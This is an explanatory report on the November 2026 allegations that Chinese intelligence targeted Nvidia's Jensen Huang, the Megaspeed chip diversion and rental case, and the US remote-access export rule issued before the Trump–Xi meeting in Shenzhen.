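# The Nvidia spying allegations and new US chip controls before the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026

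## The chips, the export controls and the path to the Shenzhen meeting

The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips that train AI models. Its co-founder Jensen Huang was chief executive until November 2026. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang, and Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) quoted the report's opening the same morning. China rejected the report a day later, according to Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026), and nobody has publicly proved the claim. Over the next three weeks Huang resigned, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely, and Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. By then the US government had spent four years trying to keep the most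 powerful of these chips away from China.

### Why the chips matter

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, a little at a time, until the model's answers improve. This is nearly all multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at once, while a graphics processing unit, which Nvidia first sold for video games, does thousands. Developers link thousands of these units in a data center to train one model, then use the same chips to run the finished model for its users. A developer with fewer or slower chips can still train a model, but the training takes longer or the model has to be smaller.

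Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Research papers and computer code can be sent abroad almost for free, but advanced chips are expensive physical objects that only a handful of factories can make. Nvidia designs its chips and pays manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan, to produce them.

The US government's stated worry about advanced chips is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that they could help China with weapons design, military modernization and mass surveillance. It pointed to China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. If China works this way, a chip in a private company's data center may end up serving the army, and banning sales to the army alone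 would achieve little. The controls therefore also cover ordinary Chinese technology companies.

### What an export license is

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular product to a particular recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for commercial goods that also have military uses and reviews license applications. Most American exports need no license. When the rules require one, the seller must tell BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and may not ship until BIS approves.

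The requirement can still apply after a product has left the US, either to a "reexport" from one foreign country to another or to an "in-country transfer", in which the product stays in the same country but its user or use changes. A Malaysian data center that passes its Nvidia servers on to a Chinese company may need US permission, even if no American takes part in the deal.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a "presumption of denial", under which applicants should expect to be refused, to "case-by-case review", in which officials consider each sale separately. The change opened the way for licensed sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip.

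BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that "China" includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules add it by name. The rules also depend on where a buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a license for advanced chips just as its parent would in China.

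There are two ways around a system like this. Diversion means sending controlled chips on to an unauthorized destination or user, for example by declaring one country on the shipping papers and trucking the servers to another. Remote access means using chips over a network, usually by renting them from a data center abroad. Diversion breaks the rules, but the rules were much harder to apply to remote access, because the customer in China receives only the results of a computation and the chip stays where it is. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress in 2025 that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Lawler's bill to close the gap passed the House of Representatives.

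### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needs a number to decide which chips count as advanced. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical top speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, summed over all its processing units. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. More digits give more precision but take more work. If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts.

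The H200, for example, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast but each number is half as long. A maker therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed at one precision instead of the other.

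A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the main controlled category, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. The category also includes some chips with a lower TPP if their performance is high enough relative to their area. Because TPP can be added across chips, BIS can also apply the measure to a whole data center, as it did in the November 2026 rule.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

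BIS first controlled AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022, when it required licenses to send China advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some of the machinery used to make them. It also claimed authority over certain chips made abroad with American software, technology or tools. Nvidia's chips, the main target, are made abroad, so the controls would not have covered them without this rule.

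The first version of the controls required a license only for chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon designed the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links and could be sold to China without a license. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and made TPP the main measure. It also extended the license requirement to more groups of countries to make the controls harder to get around.

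By December 2024 BIS was focusing more on China's efforts to build its own chip industry. It acknowledged that China was responding to the restrictions by funding domestic research and equipment makers. A long-standing objection to export controls is that they give the targeted country a reason to become self-sufficient, and BIS responded by tightening them further. The new rule covered more manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. BIS also gave sellers eight new "red flags", warning signs that a customer may be buying for someone else.

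The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, under Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster describes a long period of uncertainty afterward about which parts of the rule still applied. BIS never enforced the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until the remote access rule of November 2026.

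By the fall of 2026 the US still barred its most advanced AI chips from China, licensed some older ones, and had no settled policy for much of the rest of the world. Many in Congress thought this was too weak. Tang describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licenses for sales to China, have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

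### The truce and the September summit

The trade relationship limited how hard Washington could push. In 2025 Trump escalated a trade war with China, and China answered the American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. The two countries later agreed to a truce, which Tang calls fragile. A new chip restriction might break the truce, and either government could then do the other real damage.

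Xi made a state visit to the US from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of the results, which includes a 30-billion-dollar reciprocal tariff reduction and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The leaders also extended the truce by two months but made no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Trump said he intended to attend the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, that Xi would host in Shenzhen in November. Xi said he intended to attend the G20 summit that Trump would host in Florida later in the year.

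The governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on it in the preparatory talks, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

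Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which seems generous given what the two sides had announced. Berkowitz points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also published slightly different texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as expecting the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as expecting it "in November 2026".

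The other difference is that the Chinese text uses "AI" and the American one uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that made it the official American term. The order covers federal agencies' communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

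In American government documents since September 2026, "superintelligence" (SI) means any AI, so the "advanced SI semiconductors" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) are AI chips. Researchers generally use the word for a possible future system far more capable than any human.

### From the first report to Shenzhen

The spying claim became public on 29 October, exactly three weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, which was to be the third between Trump and Xi in 2026. The *Times* published the US officials' account that day, and *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) relayed it for Fox Business the same day. Nvidia had responded by 1 November, when ABC News last updated *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). Attention then spread to Megaspeed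 International, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

Sources differ slightly on the dates of the remote access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday 15 November, but Tang and Morrison Foerster both date the release to Monday 16 November. Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, but the rule's text ties the effective date to publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which published it on 19 November.

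Trump and Xi were both at the APEC leaders' meeting that day. Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi favored coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

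| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The *New York Times* reports that US officials believe Chinese intelligence targeted Huang | Political Wire |
| 30 October | China rejects the report | Euronews |
| By 1 November | Nvidia responds to the report | ABC News |
| Week of 9 November | Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | Tang |
| Week of 9 November | Bessent says the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia chip exports to Megaspeed | Tang |
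| Week of 9 November | Singapore confirms that it has investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" | Tang |
| 13 November | Malaysia says that it will not let itself be used to get around export controls | Tang |
| 16 November | BIS releases the remote access rule, and Trump leaves for Asia | Tang |
| 16 November | The Commerce and Justice departments issue a joint statement on their Megaspeed investigation | Tang |
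| 19 November | The remote access rule takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | EconoTimes |
| 20 November | Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | AsiaOne |

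## Megaspeed and the two routes by which Chinese companies reach restricted chips

US officials suspect Megaspeed of shipping Nvidia chips on to China and of renting chips located in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Before November 2026, shipping the chips to China was a crime if prosecutors could prove it, but companies and officials widely treated the rentals as legal.

### Shipping the chips on

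Diversion starts with a purchase that looks normal. A company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers built around Nvidia chips and tells the seller they are for a local data center. The seller checks the buyer, finds no Chinese parent company and ships the servers. While they are in transit or after they arrive, someone sends them on to China with papers that hide the destination or the contents.

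That last leg is an unlicensed reexport, which is illegal. If the buyer planned it from the start, the first sale was also part of the offense, because the declared customer was not the real one.

This is hard to prove because no single government can track the chips all the way. In March 2025, Singapore was investigating servers that had gone to Malaysia. Its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the government did not know "for certain" whether they had stayed there, and Singapore asked Malaysia and the US for more information (Fortune, 2025). It also charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to the transfer of Nvidia chips to China (Fortune, 2025).

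American prosecutors have brought larger cases. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October of a technology company's owner accused of smuggling servers to China. Fortune (2026) reported that, in another case, a New York marketing executive allegedly wrote to a business partner in 2024 that he wanted help moving Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers and that business was "lucrative".

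### Renting the chips

Chinese companies can rent restricted chips abroad without smuggling them. A cloud company buys chips for a data center in Malaysia, and a Chinese AI developer pays for time on them. The developer uploads its code and training data, trains the model on the chips, and downloads the finished model. For training, this is nearly as good as owning the chips. The main disadvantage is that the developer depends on a foreign company and foreign governments to keep the service running.

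Until November 2026, chip rentals mostly fell outside the license requirements because a rented chip neither crosses a border nor changes owners. In an October 2025 investigation of Megaspeed, reprinted in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), the *New York Times* said that data centers serving Chinese customers remotely were in a "legal gray area." This was not necessarily illegal, the *Times* said, but it could be if the data center company did so on behalf of a Chinese company.

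The legality of the rental route also depended on the cloud company's independence from China, because a company headquartered there needed a license to buy the chips. Megaspeed's independence is in dispute.

### Who owns Megaspeed

In 2023 the Chinese gaming and cloud computing company 7Road split off its overseas operation in Singapore and renamed it Megaspeed. According to the *Times* investigation, 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) also uses corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Neither finding shows that the Chinese state runs Megaspeed today.

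Megaspeed's best-known executive is Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang and whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, according to the *Times*. She had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. Her position at Megaspeed is unclear. Company papers listed her as managing director for only the first eight months, but the US government still called her chief executive in its account of a June 2025 interview. In October 2025, the *Times* reported that she had left. In November 2026, CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) described her as the controlling shareholder.

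In October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the *Times* that its customer Megaspeed belonged entirely to a company based outside China, "with no China shareholders". TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang was…* (2026) describes Alice Huang as a Chinese citizen. If she controlled Megaspeed at the time, Rizzo's statement was wrong or at least misleading. She may have acquired her stake later, or Nvidia may have counted only shareholders based in China.

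TechSpot, summarizing later reporting by the *Times*, names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as the customer renting Megaspeed's computing power. It also describes Alice Huang as part of a group of investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang Province that moved from mobile games into data centers. The group was financially tied to the Chinese defense industry through an investment in a cybersecurity subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group.

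When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday, they found only two employees there (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). A year later, CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reported empty premises. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because a cloud company's equipment is in data centers and needs few people to run it. It is better evidence that Nvidia had reason to ask where Megaspeed's money came from.

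### What Megaspeed bought, and the "$2 billion"

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024 and began receiving shipments that summer. The *Times*, citing Malaysian trade records, reported that Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another billion over the next nine. Bloomberg later described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Thairath Online. Still, its purchases of about $2 billion were less than 2 percent of the roughly $115 billion in data center sales that the *Times* gave for Nvidia in a single year.

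Most of the chips came through Aivres, a California company that the corporate-records firm WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. In 2023 the US put Inspur on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling it their technology without a license. Legal experts told the *Times* that Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is an American company. Nvidia's sales to Aivres and Aivres's sales to Megaspeed, a former branch of another Chinese company, may all have been lawful.

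The "$2 billion" in later coverage originally referred to these purchases. In October 2025 the *Times* used the figure for everything Megaspeed had bought, and reported separately that officials were examining whether "some of those chips" had gone to China. By 7 November 2026 a headline in Tom's Hardware called Megaspeed a "company accused of smuggling $2 billion in AI chips". The *Times* report did not make that accusation. Megaspeed could have smuggled at most $2 billion worth of chips from those purchases, and nobody has published an estimate of how much, if any, it smuggled.

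The *Financial Times* reported a larger figure. US officials allege that a network around Alice Huang diverted about 240,000 restricted Nvidia chips, worth some $7.5 billion, to China, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network*. The newspaper interviewed more than a dozen people and drew on hundreds of corporate filings. It described companies that could lawfully buy from Nvidia, foreign customers that passed Nvidia's vetting, and secret channels for moving servers and payments. It also reported links between the network and an alleged Cambodian crime group.

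Unlike the $2 billion, this figure refers to alleged diversion, but its meaning also varies between accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* (2026) uses the dollar figure for imports and the 240,000 figure for chips moved into China. Dividing one by the other gives about $31,000 a chip, a plausible price for an H100, the H200's predecessor, so the two numbers probably describe the same chips. If so, nearly everything the network imported went on to China, and Megaspeed must have had other chips to rent to Alibaba. Otherwise, someone has again confused the value of the chips purchased with the value of those smuggled.

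### The investigations

The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official account in a joint statement released late on 16 November 2026, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted the next morning. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and Singaporean officers also visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed Alice Huang. The visit was an end-use check, an inspection to establish whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

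The departments did not say what the inspection found. They said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in the press but did not identify it. A week earlier, the *Times* had reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). EconoTimes gave a different reason in its headline, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Both accounts could be true, and a handover to criminal investigators would be a normal reason for Commerce to stop. Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed until late November, after the delay had caused a public quarrel within the administration.

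In December two committees of the House of Representatives questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights a question about whether Huang had wanted Teter to approach the government over Megaspeed as a favor to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility". His answer does not rule out that motive, but it does not establish it either, and the committee's Republican majority wrote the summary.

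Teter and Huang also disagree about when Huang learned of the sales block. Teter testified that he told Huang about it "right away" and that Huang accepted it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang had told the committees' leaders a day earlier that he learned of it "quite a bit later".

Singapore and Malaysia have confirmed less than the American allegations might suggest, and neither government has said that Megaspeed's chips reached China. Singapore's police told the *Times* in 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for breaches of local law. Tang reports that in November 2026 the government said the case concerned servers declared for Malaysia that might have gone on to another destination. The suspected offense is a false declaration to Singapore, not a violation of American export law. Malaysia's trade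 ministry had been checking reports about Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips there since June 2025, and in November 2026 it said it was investigating whether chips had left the country again.

### Replies and criminal charges

Megaspeed told the *Times* in 2025 that it was "operating fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including American export controls. Neither the company nor Alice Huang responded to ABC News when the spying allegation appeared a year later.

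In October 2025, Rizzo said publicly that Nvidia employees had visited Megaspeed that week, "found no evidence of diversion" and seen a small commercial cloud of a kind the rules allowed. By the government's account, Nvidia had by then refused to sell to Megaspeed for about four months. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia stopped selling as a precaution after Commerce asked for records, but Rizzo's statement gave little hint that it had stopped.

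Teter defended the original decision to approve Megaspeed, testifying that its lack of revenue and its ownership structure had raised no concerns in Nvidia's review, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). But Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, had told the *Times* that he saw "many red flags", including Megaspeed's ownership claims and its possible ties to sanctioned companies. Bartnick's view is more convincing, because a new company with no revenue and billions of dollars to spend is an obvious suspect for buying on someone else's behalf.

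When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, prosecutors had not publicly charged anyone with diverting chips for Megaspeed. On 8 December, the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced such charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive. Prosecutors added him to a March 2026 case against Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, two former officials of an American server maker. According to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026), prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment to China and used companies he controlled to hide the real customers. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department describes Shao and Chang as fugitives.

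The indictment is the most specific public allegation that Megaspeed used the diversion route. The department wrote that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while also helping to divert technology (quoted in Shalev, *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). No court has yet tested the claim. The charges against Shao concern more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). If these are standard eight-chip machines, they hold somewhat over 8,000 chips, a small part of the 240,000 in the *Financial Times* report.

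Megaspeed, Nvidia and Alice Huang are not among the defendants. Scribner reports that the Department of Justice has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. The department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

Investigators could settle much of the case by comparing the serial numbers of the chips that Nvidia and Aivres sold with those in Megaspeed's data centers, since any chips diverted to China would be missing. Nvidia's visits and the June 2025 inspection may have produced a list of serial numbers, but nobody has published one. Megaspeed's rental contracts are not public either. The *Times* could not determine in 2025 who paid for the chips, and the claim that Shao financed some of the servers is so far only a partial answer.

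## The allegation that Chinese intelligence targeted Jensen Huang

The spying allegation is harder to check than the smuggling claims because it comes from classified American surveillance of Alice Huang. Anonymous US officials say that she worked for Chinese intelligence and had a close relationship with Jensen Huang. The reports do not accuse him of working for China. An intelligence service can target someone who never cooperates and never finds out, so saying that he was targeted is a much weaker claim than saying that he worked for China.

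### The two *Times* reports and what followed

Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) includes an extract from the *New York Times* report of 29 October. According to the *Times*, American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was an "intelligence asset" who passed information to Beijing, and surveillance had revealed that she was close to Jensen Huang. The *Times* also reported that officials had briefed Trump about a year earlier and that he chose not to act. It said he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales, which were helping the economy and the stock market, and of complicating trade with China. The surveillance was still going on, according to the report, and companies affiliated with Alice Huang had bought more Nvidia chips in 2026.

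The *Times* was less definite about the harm. It said Jensen Huang may have had insight into Trump's thinking about China's access to chips, and left open whether Alice Huang was learning anything about Nvidia.

The *Times* cited "people briefed on the surveillance", who spoke anonymously because the findings were classified, along with other officials, industry executives and analysts. It did not say how many sources it had, and it based the account on interviews without citing any document. People briefed on surveillance have usually heard or read someone else's summary, which may leave out doubts in the original.

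On 6 November the *Times* went further, reporting that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang. Other outlets picked up the story over the next two days. The ministry wanted to learn about American AI chips and perhaps to have Nvidia lobby for China to receive the most advanced ones, according to the extract in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026). US officials also said the two had been romantically involved, according to Moon (2026) in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*.

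These details again came from people briefed on US surveillance, possibly the same people, so the November report does not independently confirm the October one. It did refer to a document, which TechSpot describes as a memo about Alice Huang's recruitment that circulated among Trump's senior policymakers in the spring. A memo is better evidence than a conversation because its author had to settle on a wording, but this one is not public.

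The word "asset" is also vague. In *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang*, Tatlow (2026) reports three possible meanings from Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who runs the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute. Alice Huang might be a ministry officer working under business cover, which Mattis thought the least likely. She might be a willing recruit who took orders. Or the ministry might have drawn her in when she already knew Jensen Huang, exploiting a relationship it had not arranged. Tatlow stresses that nobody has confirmed that Alice Huang worked for the ministry at all.

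Knowing how she and Huang met would help decide between these possibilities. According to Tatlow, the technology publication The Information reported that Huang had known her since at least 2023 and had met her husband first, through the video game industry. Huang later testified that he did not know her husband.

On 22 November, Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) relayed a report that the ministry had set up a working group on advanced chips under its head, Chen Yixin. The group's alleged tasks include helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips, and collecting intelligence on the industry and its supply chains. If the report is accurate, the ministry had a strong motive to recruit someone like Alice Huang, but the report is not evidence that it did so.

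News organizations have not settled on one description of her. In December, NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported only that, according to US officials, she "had contact with" a Chinese spy agency. That is a much weaker claim than calling her a "spy", as reports did in early November, because a businesswoman could have contact with the agency without working for it.

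### The first replies

In Nvidia's first response, a spokesperson told ABC News that Jensen Huang's dealings with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected" because he talks with thousands of customers' executives every year. The company said it was confident that the US government would tell it about anyone who threatened American industry. It also told the news agency AFP that its regional cloud customers received "ordinary business information" and nothing relevant to national security, Euronews reported.

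After the November report, Rizzo, the Nvidia spokesman, said that the company shared no classified information with customers and that customers did not ask it to lobby Washington over China policy. TechSpot also quotes his argument that Beijing had promoted Chinese alternatives and "strictly limited imports" of Nvidia's data center products. That argument is a weak defense, because a government can limit legal imports to protect its own chipmakers and still want its spies to learn about the best foreign chips.

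Within two weeks of the first report, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair but did not name Alice Huang, according to Tatlow. Nvidia's statement about customer meetings had left out the fact most important for security, though the spokesperson may not have known it. By 9 November the company was investigating the alleged plot, according to PBS News' *What we know — and what we don't* (2026).

Alice Huang has given no known public reply. Tatlow tried to reach her through her WeChat account and Megaspeed, without success, and reported that her whereabouts were unknown. Her silence is poor evidence either way, since an innocent person in her position might also avoid reporters. Megaspeed did tell the *Times* that its "current leadership" took the matter "extremely seriously", had hired outside lawyers to investigate and would cooperate with the US government.

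### Huang's testimony in Congress

Huang first testified on 1 December, under oath, in a closed interview with two House committees that lasted nearly 12 hours. By then, Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive after about 11 days out of the job.

Huang gave few firm answers in the interview. The Republican chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That is about one every three minutes. Witnesses with good lawyers often answer this way, but The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) called him "largely evasive".

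Jensen Huang described "sporadic" communication with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months before the interview, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said he had held a security clearance at various times, but he did not recall whether he still had one or whether he had told the government about the relationship.

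Two days later Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. The hearing's title, "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls", did not mention espionage. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that "your moral failings are your own" but that any danger to national security was the Senate's business. He also demanded that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the matter. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said that the main questions concerned Nvidia's profits and the government's failure to stop the company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

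Over roughly three hours, senators asked Huang what he had disclosed about the relationship, what he knew about Megaspeed and why he had denied that chips were reaching China. Huang said the affair began in late 2024 and ended in early 2026, "something like that", according to *Jensen Huang testimony* (Bomey and Curi, 2026). If so, it continued for at least six months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to the House committee's summary of Teter's interview, he ordered the block on sales in October 2025. The affair would then still have continued after sales stopped, but for less time.

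Huang testified that he never reported the affair to the government (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*). He told senators that he had held a security clearance, which Bomey and Curi write would have required him to report a relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen. He said his lawyers had told him he did not need to. If they gave this advice during the affair, he had recognized a possible problem and asked about it, but if they gave it after the *Times* report, it does not explain his earlier silence.

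Huang also testified that he "did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy" and that officials had never given him a "defensive" briefing about her, meaning a warning that a foreign service might be using someone to get to him. His testimony is compatible with the *Times* account. If both are true, the government watched Alice Huang for at least a year and told the president about her but did not warn the supposed target. Officials may have wanted to protect the surveillance. Nvidia was wrong to assume that the government would tell it about such a threat.

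Huang did have warnings about her employer, Megaspeed. According to NPR, he said he first learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers. By his own dates, Huang began the affair at about the time he learned of the investigation, or soon afterward.

Huang also acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China. He said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. Warren asked him to certify that he was not lying, and he replied that his statement was truthful "in the context of your question". Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, told him she could not tell whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

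Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked Huang what he had told Nvidia's board and then proposed subpoenaing its members. Scott and Warren said they would consider it. During the hearing, Trump defended Huang on social media and asked for the investigation to be "concise".

### How strong the evidence is

The allegation combines several claims, and the public evidence for them varies widely.

| Claim | Who asserts it | Public evidence |
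|---|---|---|
| Huang and Alice Huang had a relationship | Huang, under oath, and anonymous US officials | Strong |
| She worked for or with Chinese intelligence | Anonymous US officials | Limited |
| She sought access to Huang or influence over Nvidia | Anonymous US officials; Teter describes requests for help | Good for the requests, weak for an intelligence motive |
| Huang knew that she had ties to Chinese intelligence | No official on the record; Huang denies it | None |
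| Secrets or chips reached China as a result | Lawmakers and anonymous officials raise the possibility | Weak |

The relationship is no longer in dispute. Photographs show the two at a Taipei bar in 2024, and a Taiwanese broadcaster filmed them in a restaurant there in May 2025. Huang's testimony is much better evidence of the relationship, though the exact dates still depend on his memory.

The claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence deserves more weight than a rumor. American agencies watched her for at least a year, according to the *Times*, and officials took their findings to the president. US intelligence probably did reach this conclusion, but it is less certain that the conclusion is right. Nearly everything known about it comes from anonymous sources who described classified material to one newspaper. Some of them may have wanted tougher chip controls, and the first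 report came out three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi.

Tatlow recounts the case of Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer who invited engineers from GE Aviation and other companies to give talks in China. A GE employee cooperating with the FBI lured him to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Prosecutors had a witness and had to prove their claims at trial. Nobody has publicly presented comparable evidence about Alice Huang, and she is not a defendant in the Megaspeed smuggling case.

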